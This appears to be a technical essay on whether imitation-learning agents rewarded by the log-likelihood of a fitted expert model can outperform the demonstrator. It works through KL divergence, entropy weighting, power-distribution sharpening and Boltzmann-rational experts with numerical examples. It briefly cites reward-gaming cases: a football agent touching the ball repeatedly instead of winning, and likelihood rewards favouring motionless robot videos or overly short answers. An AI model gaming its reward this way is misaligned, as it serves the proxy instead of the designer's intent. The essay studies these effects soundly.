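# Whether rewards derived from expert likelihood cap performance at the demonstrator's level

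## What does it mean to reward an agent for behaving as an expert probably would?

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from records of a person or program that already has it, such as a surgeon operating, a person driving, or another program playing a video game. Most methods train the learner to copy what the records contain. In a smaller group of methods, the designer fits a statistical model to the expert's behaviour, then trains a separate agent by trial and error using a likelihood reward, which rises as the agent's behaviour becomes more probable under the model. The appeal is that nobody has to write a reward by hand, which *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) calls laborious and prone to undesirable outcomes.

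Researchers disagree about whether an agent rewarded for resembling an expert can outperform that expert. The dispute matters for safety as well as skill, because some researchers argue that staying close to human behaviour protects against harm. They draw on the quantilizer, a proposed agent that samples at random from the higher-scoring part of a trusted range of behaviour.

### The two-stage recipe

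In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one full attempt, and the sum of its rewards is the return. (Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ.) Training changes the policy to increase the average return. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a maze that subtracts one point per time step, so that the shortest route has the highest return.

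In a maze, the designer can say in one line what counts as success. For tasks where this is harder, *Imitation with Neural Density Models* (Kim, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) sets out a two-phase procedure. The designer first fits a generative model to the expert's recordings, adjusting its parameters to make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. The designer then freezes the model and puts an agent in the environment. After each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the frozen model assigns to what just happened. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on this reward, without using the task's true score.

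Versions of the method differ mainly in what they model. Kim and colleagues model pairs of states and actions. VIPER, a system by Escontrela and colleagues, models video frames and gives the agent a reward of ln p(next frame | frames so far), so it can use recordings that don't include the expert's actions. *IL-flOw* (2022) scores each new state given the previous one, using a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that computes probability densities. Diffusion Reward, a variant that *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as a baseline, estimates how uncertain a video model is about what follows and uses the negative of that uncertainty as the reward. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, lists prediction likelihood and uncertainty measures of this sort among the current sources of reward for robots.

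The reward uses a logarithm because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Suppose an attempt has three steps, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole attempt is the product, 0.2. The rewards are the natural logarithms of the three probabilities, −0.69, −0.22 and −0.69, and their sum is −1.61, the logarithm of 0.2. So an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards also maximises the probability of the whole attempt. A second attempt with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores lower, at −2.51, because the one step an expert would be unlikely to take outweighs the two likely ones.

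### Cloning and adversarial imitation

Behavioural cloning uses no reward. The designer treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct output, and fits the policy by supervised learning. Cloning can be confused with a likelihood reward because both use log-probabilities. Cloning trains the learner's policy to give high probability to the expert's actions, whereas a likelihood reward is high when a model of the expert gives high probability to the agent's actions.

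A cloned policy also gets no practice in the environment, which is its known weakness. A small mistake takes the learner into a state the expert rarely visited, where the recordings offer little guidance, so another mistake becomes more likely. Kim and colleagues cite the standard worst-case result that the gap between learner and expert can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Adversarial imitation uses a reward that changes during training. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a second network, the discriminator, to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the agent's, and rewarded the agent for pairs that the discriminator could not tell from the expert's. The agent and the discriminator train in alternation. Kim and colleagues object that this alternation is unstable and has no general guarantee of converging. Escontrela and colleagues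 add that discriminators often rely on details irrelevant to the task. A likelihood reward, by contrast, comes from a frozen model and stays the same throughout the agent's training, so any limit it imposes is set from the start.

### Comparing an agent's behaviour with an expert's

An expert rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so the target for imitation is a distribution over behaviours. The mode of this distribution is the most probable behaviour, and its support is the set of behaviours with nonzero probability.

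The most probable outcome of a random process can be very different from a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A thousand flips typically give about 600 heads, but the most probable single sequence is a thousand heads in a row, which in practice never occurs. The all-heads sequence has a log-probability of about −511, compared with about −673 for any particular sequence with 600 heads. An agent that could choose the result of each flip and was rewarded only for log-probability would choose heads every time.

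Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p over the outcomes, and is zero when one outcome is certain. In Santana's two examples with three possible temperatures, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 give an entropy of about 1.03, while the more lopsided 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64. If a designer adds an entropy bonus to the likelihood reward, the agent gets more reward for varying its actions, and an agent that always plays heads gets no bonus.

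The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(q‖p) = average, over outcomes drawn from q, of [ln q(x) − ln p(x)]

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Santana compares a true forecast of 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain with two approximations. The first gives 50% sun, 30% cloud and 20% rain, and has a divergence of 0.085. The second gives 40% sun, 40% cloud and 20% rain, and has a divergence of 0.184. The result also depends on the order of the distributions in the formula. If q is the agent and p the expert, an agent that performs only one of two equally common expert behaviours has a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. If it ever does something to which the expert gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

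The formula also splits in two, and both Kim and colleagues and Escontrela and colleagues build on the split:

−KL(agent‖expert) = average log-probability under the expert distribution + entropy of the agent's behaviour

The first term is the likelihood reward, and the second is the bonus for variety, which the designer can weight by a factor λ. At λ = 1 the agent's objective is the negative of the divergence, so the agent does best by matching the expert's distribution. At λ = 0 only the log-probability remains, and the agent moves toward the mode of that distribution. Entropy over whole trajectories is hard to compute, so in practice designers substitute a bound on it or a general exploration bonus, and the objective matches the formula only approximately.

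Whole trajectories are unwieldy, and for questions about return a summary will do. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Ho and Ermon define it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

that is, the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, times the discounted frequency with which the policy reaches s. A policy's average return is then a weighted sum: the reward of each pair times its occupancy.

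The expert's support is larger than the set of state-action pairs in the recordings. In a large environment, most pairs never appear in a finite sample. Ho and Ermon point out that an agent required to match the sample exactly would be barred from all of these missing pairs, simply for lack of data. A fitted model assigns probability to some of them. *IL-flOw* does this deliberately by adding noise to the expert data, which extends the support smoothly beyond the recorded points. How far a model spreads its probability, and in which directions, therefore depends partly on the designer's choices and partly on accidents of the architecture.

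### What counts as beating the expert

Suppose a demonstrator plays a game three times and scores 60, 80 and 100, for an average of 80. An agent that reproduces the 100-point run every time beats the demonstrator's average and ties the best demonstration, but does nothing new. A second agent uses only recorded moves, but joins the opening of one run to the ending of another and scores 115, beating the best demonstration. A third agent finds a route that appears in no recording, but scores only 40.

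"Beating the expert" can mean three things, and whether a likelihood reward allows it depends on which is meant. An agent can exceed the expert's average return without any new behaviour by favouring the expert's better attempts over the worse ones, but a likelihood reward may not favour the better ones. To exceed the best single demonstration, the agent has to recombine pieces of the demonstrations or execute them more reliably. Where chance plays a part, the best demonstration's score may also be partly due to luck that no policy can repeat on average. Whether the agent finds behaviour absent from every demonstration depends on how the model treats behaviour outside the demonstrations, and such behaviour won't necessarily score higher.

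Comparing an agent with its demonstrator is harder when the recordings have been selected. For VIPER, Escontrela and colleagues had programs play 1,000 episodes of each task and kept only the best 50 for simulated control tasks and the best 100 for Atari games. An agent that matched those clips perfectly would outscore the average of the program that produced them, because the clips were selected using the true score. "The demonstrator's level" means the demonstrator's average return by default, but with filtered data the comparison depends heavily on whether that average covers all the attempts or only the selected ones.

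The same work includes a clear example of an agent learning behaviour that no demonstration showed. The training videos covered 23 tasks on one robot arm and 30 on another, with 20 tasks in common. For a combination of arm and task missing from the videos, the model assigned higher likelihood to competent attempts than to random ones, and an agent learned the task from the resulting reward. The behaviour was new because it transferred a task shown on one arm to another arm that also appeared in the videos, not because the agent discovered a strategy that the expert had missed.

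Other researchers deliberately encourage agents to explore beyond the demonstrations. *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model* (2020) replaces the single reward with a family of rewards to make exploration more varied. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add one bonus for uncertain state-action pairs and another for curiosity about states away from the demonstrations, and report better-than-expert results on Atari games and simulated robots. Both methods add something to imitation, so neither shows how well an agent can perform when rewarded only for resembling the expert.

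### The imitation ceiling and the reply to it

The imitation ceiling is the claim that an agent trained only to resemble a demonstrator cannot exceed the demonstrator's level. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, treats this as close to a matter of definition, since the learner is not generally designed to outperform the expert. Imitation is still useful for other purposes, according to the survey, such as replacing a slow planning algorithm with a fast network. The methods it lists as exceptions to the ceiling all use additional mechanisms to refine the policy. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) argues that without a true reward or some other correcting signal, the learner cannot improve on the expert's mistakes and will reproduce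 them. The method it proposes outperforms mediocre experts because it also receives the environment's reward.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more broadly that imitating humans is probably not enough on its own to produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks. They also argue that when rewards come from a human who judges actions before seeing their consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that the judge undervalues. A likelihood reward seems open to the same objection, since it depends on how likely an expert would be to act that way and not on the results.

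The argument against a cap starts from the difference between a policy and a reward. A cloned policy has nothing more to learn once it matches the expert's recorded behaviour. A reward applies to any behaviour, including behaviour the expert never tried, and an agent can practise against it for as long as computing power allows. In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accept a version of this argument for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that the expert seems to be pursuing. They say that an agent that optimises the inferred reward may perform as well as the expert or even better. If a demonstrator understands the task but executes it clumsily, a reward that captures the aim but not the clumsiness gives the agent room to improve on the demonstrator.

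That reply is sound for a reward that captures the aim. A likelihood reward measures how probable the behaviour is for the expert, so it is highest for the expert's most probable behaviour, which may not be the best for the task. Even an inferred reward can lead back to the expert. Ho and Ermon proved that if inverse reinforcement learning can choose any reward function, with no penalty for complexity, then an agent that optimises that reward plus an entropy bonus visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert did.

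## When is copying the expert exactly what the objective asks for?

Ho and Ermon's theorem concerns a reward that an algorithm infers from the expert's behaviour. A likelihood reward also makes copying the expert optimal, and does so more directly, provided the entropy bonus has exactly the right weight. With any other weight, the agent's best behaviour differs from the expert's, and the agent may earn more or less than the expert.

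Suppose an expert's attempts at a task follow one of three trajectories, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The returns are 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, so the expert averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8. The agent can choose any of the three. Its reward depends only on the expert's probabilities, and it never observes the returns.

### The optimum at λ = 1

Let q(τ) be the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ, and p_E(τ) the probability that the expert does. For whole trajectories, the split of the KL divergence into likelihood and entropy is

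E_q[ln p_E(τ)] + H(q) = −KL(q‖p_E)

where E_q is an average over the agent's trajectories and H(q) is their entropy. An agent with λ = 1 maximises the left side.

The divergence has a unique minimum, because ln x is never more than x − 1 and equals it only at x = 1. Setting x = p_E/q for each trajectory the agent produces,

−KL(q‖p_E) = Σ q ln(p_E/q) ≤ Σ q (p_E/q − 1) = Σ p_E − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the expert's probabilities for those trajectories add up to at most 1. The whole chain equals zero only if the agent and expert give every trajectory the same probability.

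In the example, an agent that copies the expert has an average log-likelihood of −1.03 and an entropy of 1.03, for a total of 0. An agent that picks evenly among the three trajectories gets −0.07. One that always produces A gets the lowest total, −0.69, although its return would be 10.

Average return is Σ q(τ)R(τ), so two agents with the same trajectory distribution have the same average return. The λ = 1 agent therefore averages 6.8, as the expert does. The derivation doesn't use R, so whatever the task rewards, a fully trained agent does neither better nor worse than the expert on average. Individual attempts can still score above the average, and the agent scores 10 on half of its attempts, as the expert does.

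Kim and colleagues use the same identity with occupancy measures in place of trajectories, which makes the requirement weaker. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) proves that the divergence between two policies' trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between their average state-action distributions, so matching trajectories guarantees matching occupancies, but the reverse may fail. Matching occupancies is enough to limit the policy to the expert's average return, since that return depends only on occupancies.

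In practice, training does not make an agent match its expert perfectly. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) bounds how much return a language model can lose when it only approximates its target distribution. Applied to an agent that approximates an expert, the same inequality limits the difference in their average returns to the range of possible returns times √(KL/2), where KL is the remaining divergence between them. If returns run from 0 to 10 and the KL is 0.02, the agent's average return can be at most one point above or below the expert's. An imperfectly trained agent may therefore beat its expert slightly, but only by accident, because the objective does not distinguish errors that raise the return from errors that lower it.

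The agent matches the fitted model, so if the model is wrong about how often the expert does C, the ceiling is the model's average return rather than the expert's. The exact match also depends on the reward being a logarithm. Kim and colleagues point out that some earlier methods used simpler fixed rewards, such as an estimate of whether a state-action pair lies in the expert's support, which cannot guarantee that the agent recovers the expert's policy. In the example, a support reward would be the same for A, B and C, so the agent could average anything from 0 to 10.

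### Changing the entropy weight

With a general entropy weight, the agent maximises E_q[ln p_E(τ)] + λH(q). Dividing by λ doesn't change which q is best, and gives

E_q[ln p_E(τ)^(1/λ)] + H(q)

This is the λ = 1 objective with p_E^(1/λ) in place of p_E. The powers don't add up to 1, so they need dividing by their total, Z, which adds only a constant to the objective. The argument for λ = 1 then applies again, and the unique optimum is

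q_λ(τ) = p_E(τ)^(1/λ) / Z

At λ = 0.5 the exponent is 2. The squares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which total 0.38, so the agent produces A with probability 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66. The table shows how the three probabilities change with λ, and the resulting average returns under two sets of task rewards.

| λ | A | B | C | Average if returns are 10, 6, 0 | Average if returns are 4, 10, 5 |
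|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 | 6.09 | 6.19 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 6.80 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 8.00 | 5.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 9.33 | 4.70 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Lowering λ shifts the agent's probability toward A under both sets of rewards, because nothing in its training distinguishes them. With returns of 10, 6 and 0, the agent's average return rises well above the expert's. With returns of 4, 10 and 5, the expert's most likely trajectory has the lowest return, and the agent's average falls from 6 to 4. Raising λ above 1 flattens the distribution, which in the second case takes the agent slightly above the expert. The expert's average return is therefore an exact ceiling only at λ = 1, and moving λ in either direction may raise or lower the agent's return.

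Researchers on language models know this family as the power distribution. Karan and Du proposed sampling from it in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), as a way to get better answers from a model without further training. Tomihari and Sato show that it is also the optimum of a common training objective, in which a model earns its own original log-probability as a reward and pays a penalty, b × KL(q‖p), for moving away from the original distribution p. Such a penalty might seem to hold the model at p. But expanding the divergence gives

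E_q[ln p] − b KL(q‖p) = (1 + b) E_q[ln p] + b H(q)

The entropy term always has the smaller weight, so the effective λ is b/(1 + b), which is below 1 for any finite penalty. The optimum is p^(1 + 1/b). With b = 1, the agent in the example behaves as it does at λ = 0.5. A designer who rewards likelihood and penalises divergence from the expert is therefore asking for a policy sharper than the expert's, however large the penalty.

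Sharpening has no effect, whatever the value of λ, if the expert always produces the same trajectory, because that trajectory's probability is 1 and raising 1 to any power leaves it at 1. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning*, prove a related result for a different reward, the density of the expert's state-action pairs divided by the density of the agent's states. If the expert's policy is deterministic, the best policy under this reward is the expert's own, even without an entropy bonus.

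The formula also sharpens whole trajectories, which can give a different result from sharpening each move separately. Suppose an expert opens with move a 60% of the time and then picks evenly among three continuations, and opens with move b 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Squaring the probabilities of the opening moves alone would raise the share of a from 60% to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole trajectories gives 0.04 for each of the three that start with a and 0.16 for the one that starts with b, so the share of a falls to 43%. Tomihari and Sato prove that, in general, whole-trajectory sharpening favours moves after which the expert's behaviour is more predictable, compared with step-by-step sharpening. Those moves may or may not lead to high return.

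### When sharpening raises the return

The table suggests that sharpening helps when likely trajectories are also good ones. To make this precise, let β = 1/λ, so that the agent's distribution is q_β = p_E^β / Z. Differentiating its logarithm gives

d ln q_β(τ)/dβ = ln p_E(τ) − E_β[ln p_E]

where E_β is an average under q_β. A trajectory gains probability if its log-likelihood is above the current average, and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by q_β(τ)R(τ) and adding up over trajectories gives the rate at which average return changes:

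dE_β[R]/dβ = Cov_β(R, ln p_E)

The covariance is positive when trajectories with above-average returns tend to have above-average likelihoods. Tomihari and Sato prove this identity for language models. In the example, the covariance at λ = 1 is 1.37 for returns of 10, 6 and 0, so raising β from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.14 to the average return. For returns of 4, 10 and 5, the covariance is −0.43.

The covariance depends on the current distribution, so a gain can turn into a loss as sharpening continues. If A, B and C return 6, 10 and 0, the expert averages 6.0. The agent's average rises to 6.32 at λ = 0.5 and to about 6.38 at λ = 1/3, then falls to 6.32 at λ = 0.25 and back to 6.0 at the mode. Mild sharpening helps because the agent produces C less often. Once C has almost disappeared, further sharpening mostly replaces B with A, which has a lower return. B is the best trajectory, but no value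 of λ makes the agent always produce it.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out the case where an attempt simply succeeds or fails. If P is the probability of success, then

dP/dβ = P(1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-likelihood of successes minus that of failures. As β grows, δ approaches the log-likelihood of the single most likely success minus that of the single most likely failure. It can therefore start positive and end negative, which means that successes are more likely on average but the most likely trajectory of all is a failure. It can also start negative and end positive, in which case sharpening hurts before it helps.

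These formulas are convenient to test on language models, because a model's own choices determine the whole text. Xiao and colleagues sampled answers to 20 competition mathematics problems from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Of the five problems whose curves they show, one reached its highest accuracy only at 16, one was already perfect at 2, and three did best at an intermediate value. Using 2 for every problem lowered accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points compared with the best exponent for each problem, and using 4 lowered it by 17.

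Tomihari and Sato tested the covariance condition more directly. They built artificial rewards whose correlation with log-likelihood ranged from positive to negative, and found that the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance. As a control, they sharpened a model with random weights, which made its answers more probable but left its accuracy at zero.

Both experiments sampled with Karan and Du's approximate method. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that samplers of this kind don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computing, and mostly search for high-probability text. So the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for the exact formula, though the formula also has a proof.

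### Behaviour the expert never tries

We can add a trajectory D, with a return of 20, that the expert never produces. Its probability under the expert is 0, and 0 raised to any positive power is 0, so the optimal agent never produces D at any λ above zero. At λ = 0 the agent always chooses A. The covariance formula doesn't reflect the missed opportunity, because it covers only the expert's support.

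A fitted model may give D some probability by accident or by design. Suppose it gives D 1% and shrinks the other three in proportion. At λ = 1, the agent tries D once in a hundred attempts. At λ = 0.5, which sharpens the distribution, it tries D about once in 3,700. Flattening the distribution with λ = 2 raises D to 5.6% of attempts, but it also makes every other rare trajectory more common, including the disastrous ones. Settings that concentrate the agent on the expert's most likely trajectories therefore also suppress new ones, and D's return of 20 has no effect on how often the agent tries it.

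### Probable and typical trajectories

The expert produces the mode half the time in the three-trajectory example, but may never produce it in a long task. For example, with the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, all heads is the most probable single sequence of 1,000 flips, but roughly 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences have exactly 600 heads. Together, those sequences come up in about 2.6% of runs, and about 95% of runs have between 570 and 630 heads. According to *typicality addendum* (2020), a machine learning blog post, people find this unintuitive because they think about the number of heads and forget that each order is a separate outcome.

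An agent that controls the coin can depart from typical behaviour before it reaches the mode. Because the flips are independent, sharpening the distribution over whole sequences is the same as sharpening each flip. At λ = 0.5 the chance of heads becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and the agent typically gets about 692 heads. The original coin reaches that many about once in a billion runs. At λ = 0.25 the typical count is 835. A change in λ that only tilts the odds in a three-way choice can, over a thousand steps, lead to behaviour that the expert would almost never produce.

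Whether this raises the return depends on what the expert's more common step achieves. If each head is a well-executed move and each tail a slip, the all-heads agent avoids the expert's slips and far outperforms it. But if heads means waiting and tails means acting, the agent waits forever and its return doesn't improve on the expert's.

Something like the second outcome has happened in practice. When Escontrela and colleagues trained their video model on robot-arm recordings at the full frame rate, the model assigned high likelihood to motionless videos, and the resulting agents rarely touched anything. The researchers suspected that the arm moved too little between neighbouring frames, and they fixed the problem by using every fourth frame. They also cite a finding that the most likely image under a model of handwritten digits is often a blank background, which never occurs in the training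 set.

Differences in trajectory length add another distortion. When a model assigns probabilities to discrete steps, each extra step multiplies the total by a number no greater than 1, which favors short trajectories. Talwar and colleagues trained language models to match the power distribution closely, instead of approximating it by sampling. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short, but the instruction-tuned version did not. The researchers concluded that sharpening needs a model with a strong prior over length. The cruder samplers had avoided the collapse only because they never got close to the true optimum.

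These cases are the main argument for the entropy term, and experiments by Escontrela and colleagues with different entropy weights support it. But a weight of 1, which removes the problem completely, also restores the exact performance ceiling.

### What the agent can control

The formula p_E^(1/λ) assumes that the agent can produce any distribution over trajectories. In a deterministic environment, an agent that remembers its past can do this because its actions determine everything that happens. In a random environment, it can't produce every distribution because it controls only its own actions.

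At λ = 1 this is usually harmless. The expert faced the same chance events, so an agent that acts as the expert did will also produce the expert's distribution of trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the algebra. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its action probabilities and environment probabilities. If the agent and expert share an environment, the environment terms cancel in the KL divergence, leaving a reward for each action plus the entropy of the agent's choice of action.

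When λ is below 1, the formula can specify a distribution that no policy can produce. Suppose an expert's jump succeeds 90% of the time, and only luck determines whether it does. Squaring the probabilities of success and failure and renormalising them would raise the success rate to 98.8%, but the agent can't achieve this through its choice of actions. Levine warns that an agent that plans as though it could influence luck will take dangerous risks, because it expects to avoid the rare bad outcomes. Holding the environment fixed and optimising only the policy solves this problem. The agent then gets as close as it can to the sharpened distribution, and the covariance condition is no longer exact but still serves as a guide.

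When outcomes are partly random, it also matters which entropy the designer rewards. Suppose an expert chooses equally often between two doors. One always leads to the same room, and the other leads at random to one of ten rooms. A model trained on videos of the expert gives probability 0.5 to the trajectory through the first door and 0.05 to each of the ten trajectories through the second. With λ = 1 and a bonus for the entropy of whole trajectories, the agent uses the doors equally, because the bonus for the variety of rooms behind the second door offsets their lower likelihoods. If the bonus covers only the agent's choice of door, the agent takes the first one 91% of the time. It then favours the predictable door more than the expert does, even with λ = 1 and regardless of what the rooms contain. Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that a video model trained on data with a random element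 may lead the agent to prefer states where the model is less uncertain.

A reward that scores only the expert's action in each state would avoid this bias, because the environment's terms would cancel. But it needs recordings that include actions, which videos generally lack. The substitutes that designers use for the entropy term also make the match less exact. Kim and colleagues use a bound that combines variety in the agent's actions with how well each state predicts the next, and weights each part separately. VIPER's exploration bonus rewards novelty or disagreement among predictive models. A nominal weight of 1 does not guarantee an exact match in either system.

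The agent may also be unable to match the expert, because many policies can express only one preferred action in each state, with some spread around it. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that all divergences have the same optimum when an exact match is possible, but that the choice of divergence matters when the policy is restricted. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A policy trained to give high probability to all the driver's actions may spread across both sides and the middle, where the obstacle is. KL(agent‖expert), the divergence behind the likelihood reward, heavily penalises actions the driver never takes, so the policy tends to settle on one side. If passing on the left has a return of 10 and passing on the right has a return of 6, the driver averages 8,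 while the agent gets close to either 10 or 6. Both sides score equally under the objective, so chance during training determines whether this agent beats the driver.

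## Does what an expert does most often reveal what is best?

Sharpening an expert's behaviour raises the return when the expert's likelier trajectories are also its better ones. To rely on this, a designer needs a theory of how experts make mistakes. The standard theory is Boltzmann rationality, under which an expert sometimes chooses badly but makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. For such an expert, the log-probability of an action contains the true reward, and an agent that maximises it can do better than the expert. Real experts also have habits, shared misconceptions and modest ambitions, and a likelihood reward can strengthen those too.

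### Rewards inside probabilities

A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses actions with probability

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, including whatever follows from it, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature, α, sets how random the expert is. When α is near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when α is very high, it chooses almost evenly among the actions.

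Suppose an attempt is a single choice among three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and α is 1. The expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and an average reward of 1.575. The log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, each 2.41 below the true reward. An agent that maximises log-probability with no entropy bonus always takes the first action and earns 2. With an entropy bonus weighted by λ = 0.5, the agent averages 1.85.

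Sharpening can't lower the expected return of a Boltzmann-rational expert. The log-probability of a trajectory is its return divided by α, minus a constant, so its covariance with the return is the variance of the return divided by α, which is never negative. The earlier expert chose trajectories with returns of 4, 10 and 5 with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. That expert was not Boltzmann-rational, and sharpening lowered its expected return.

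The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, derive it by finding the most random distribution q with a given average reward. Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives ln q + 1 − k × r − c = 0, where k and c are constants that enforce the constraints, so q is proportional to exp(k × r). Of all the mixes of the three actions with an average reward of 1.575, the expert's is the most random. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies this in reverse, looking for the reward under which a maximum-entropy expert would produce the recorded behaviour. The principle is a rule for guessing when little else is known about the expert, not evidence about how people choose.

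### Attempts with many steps

In a longer attempt, the value of an action depends on what the expert will do afterwards. The maximum-entropy theory assumes that the expert maximises the true reward plus α times the entropy of its own choices, so it places some value on having several good options. The resulting "soft" values are

V(s) = α ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × average V(s′)

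where s′ is the next state. Because Z(s) equals exp(V(s)/α), taking the logarithm of the expert's policy gives

α ln π_E(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γ × average V(s′) − V(s)

The middle expression, Q − V, is the soft advantage. The right-hand expression is the true reward plus the change in value from one state to the next.

Adding a change in value to a reward is called potential-based shaping, and it leaves the agent's best policy the same as under the true reward. Other kinds of shaping can change the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. With potential-based shaping, the agent gains extra reward when it enters a good state and loses it again when it leaves. As long as the value at the end of the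 attempt is zero, the additions over a whole attempt cancel except for −V at the starting state, which the agent can't change.

A two-step example shows the cancellation. At the start, the expert can go right, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or go left, which gives no reward and leads to a room with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 0. With α and γ both 1, the room has a soft value of ln(e² + 1) = 2.13 and the start has a soft value of 2.41. The expert goes left 75.5% of the time and then takes the better action 88.1% of the time. The log-probabilities of these two choices, −0.28 and −0.13, add up to −0.41, which is the return of 2 minus the start's soft value of 2.41. Going right has a log-probability of −1.41, which is 1 minus 2.41. An agent that maximises the total log-probability goes left, takes the better action and gets a return of 2, while the expert's average return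 is 1.575.

The expert's most frequent action in a given state may not be the best one, so the agent has to maximise the likelihood of the whole attempt. Suppose that going right gives a reward of 2, and going left leads to a room with ten actions that each give a reward of 1. The expert values the variety in the room and goes left 79% of the time. An agent that copied the expert's most common move at each step would go left and get 1. But the attempt that goes right has a probability of 21%, and each of the ten that go left has a probability of only 7.9%, so an agent that maximises the likelihood of the whole attempt goes right and gets 2.

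This result depends on which kind of Boltzmann-rational expert made the recordings. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) defines the term differently. Its expert values each action as though it would act perfectly afterwards, so it places no value on variety. If each of the ten actions in the room gives a reward of 2 and going right gives 1, this expert goes left 73% of the time and then chooses equally among the ten actions. Each possible attempt that goes left therefore has a probability of 7.3%, compared with 27% for going right. A likelihood-maximising agent goes right and gets a reward of 1, below the expert's average of 1.73.

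A designer who knew that the expert was of this kind could correct the reward by subtracting, in each state, the log-probability of the expert's most likely action. The result is proportional to the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) proves that using the optimal advantage as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the true reward.

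### Why the identity alone proves little

If the designer adds an entropy bonus at the expert's own temperature (the λ = 1 case), the agent copies the expert. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) has a short proof. With ln π_E as the reward and a temperature of 1, a value of zero in every state solves the equations above, because the exponentials of the log-probabilities are the probabilities, which add up to 1, and ln 1 is 0. Later states then add nothing to the value of an action, so the best policy is exp(ln π_E), which is π_E. At a lower temperature, the agent pursues the same hidden reward less randomly than the expert did. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms that shaping leaves a maximum-entropy agent's policy unchanged and that multiplying the reward by a larger number tends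 to make the policy less random.

The same proof works for any policy, including a novice's or a saboteur's, because the probabilities of any policy add up to 1. Every policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is therefore Boltzmann-rational for some reward, namely its own log-probability. So the mathematics can't establish that the reward derived from an expert's probabilities is the one the designer cares about, because that depends on the expert.

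Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with language models in *Beyond Imitation*. They derive the same identity for a model fine-tuned on expert answers, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and conclude that the model's log-probability has the same optimal policies as the task reward. But they don't train on the log-probability directly, because it favours short answers. If it really measured the quality of an answer, the best answer would score highest, whatever its length. They remove the length bias by subtracting the log-probability under an earlier version of the model.

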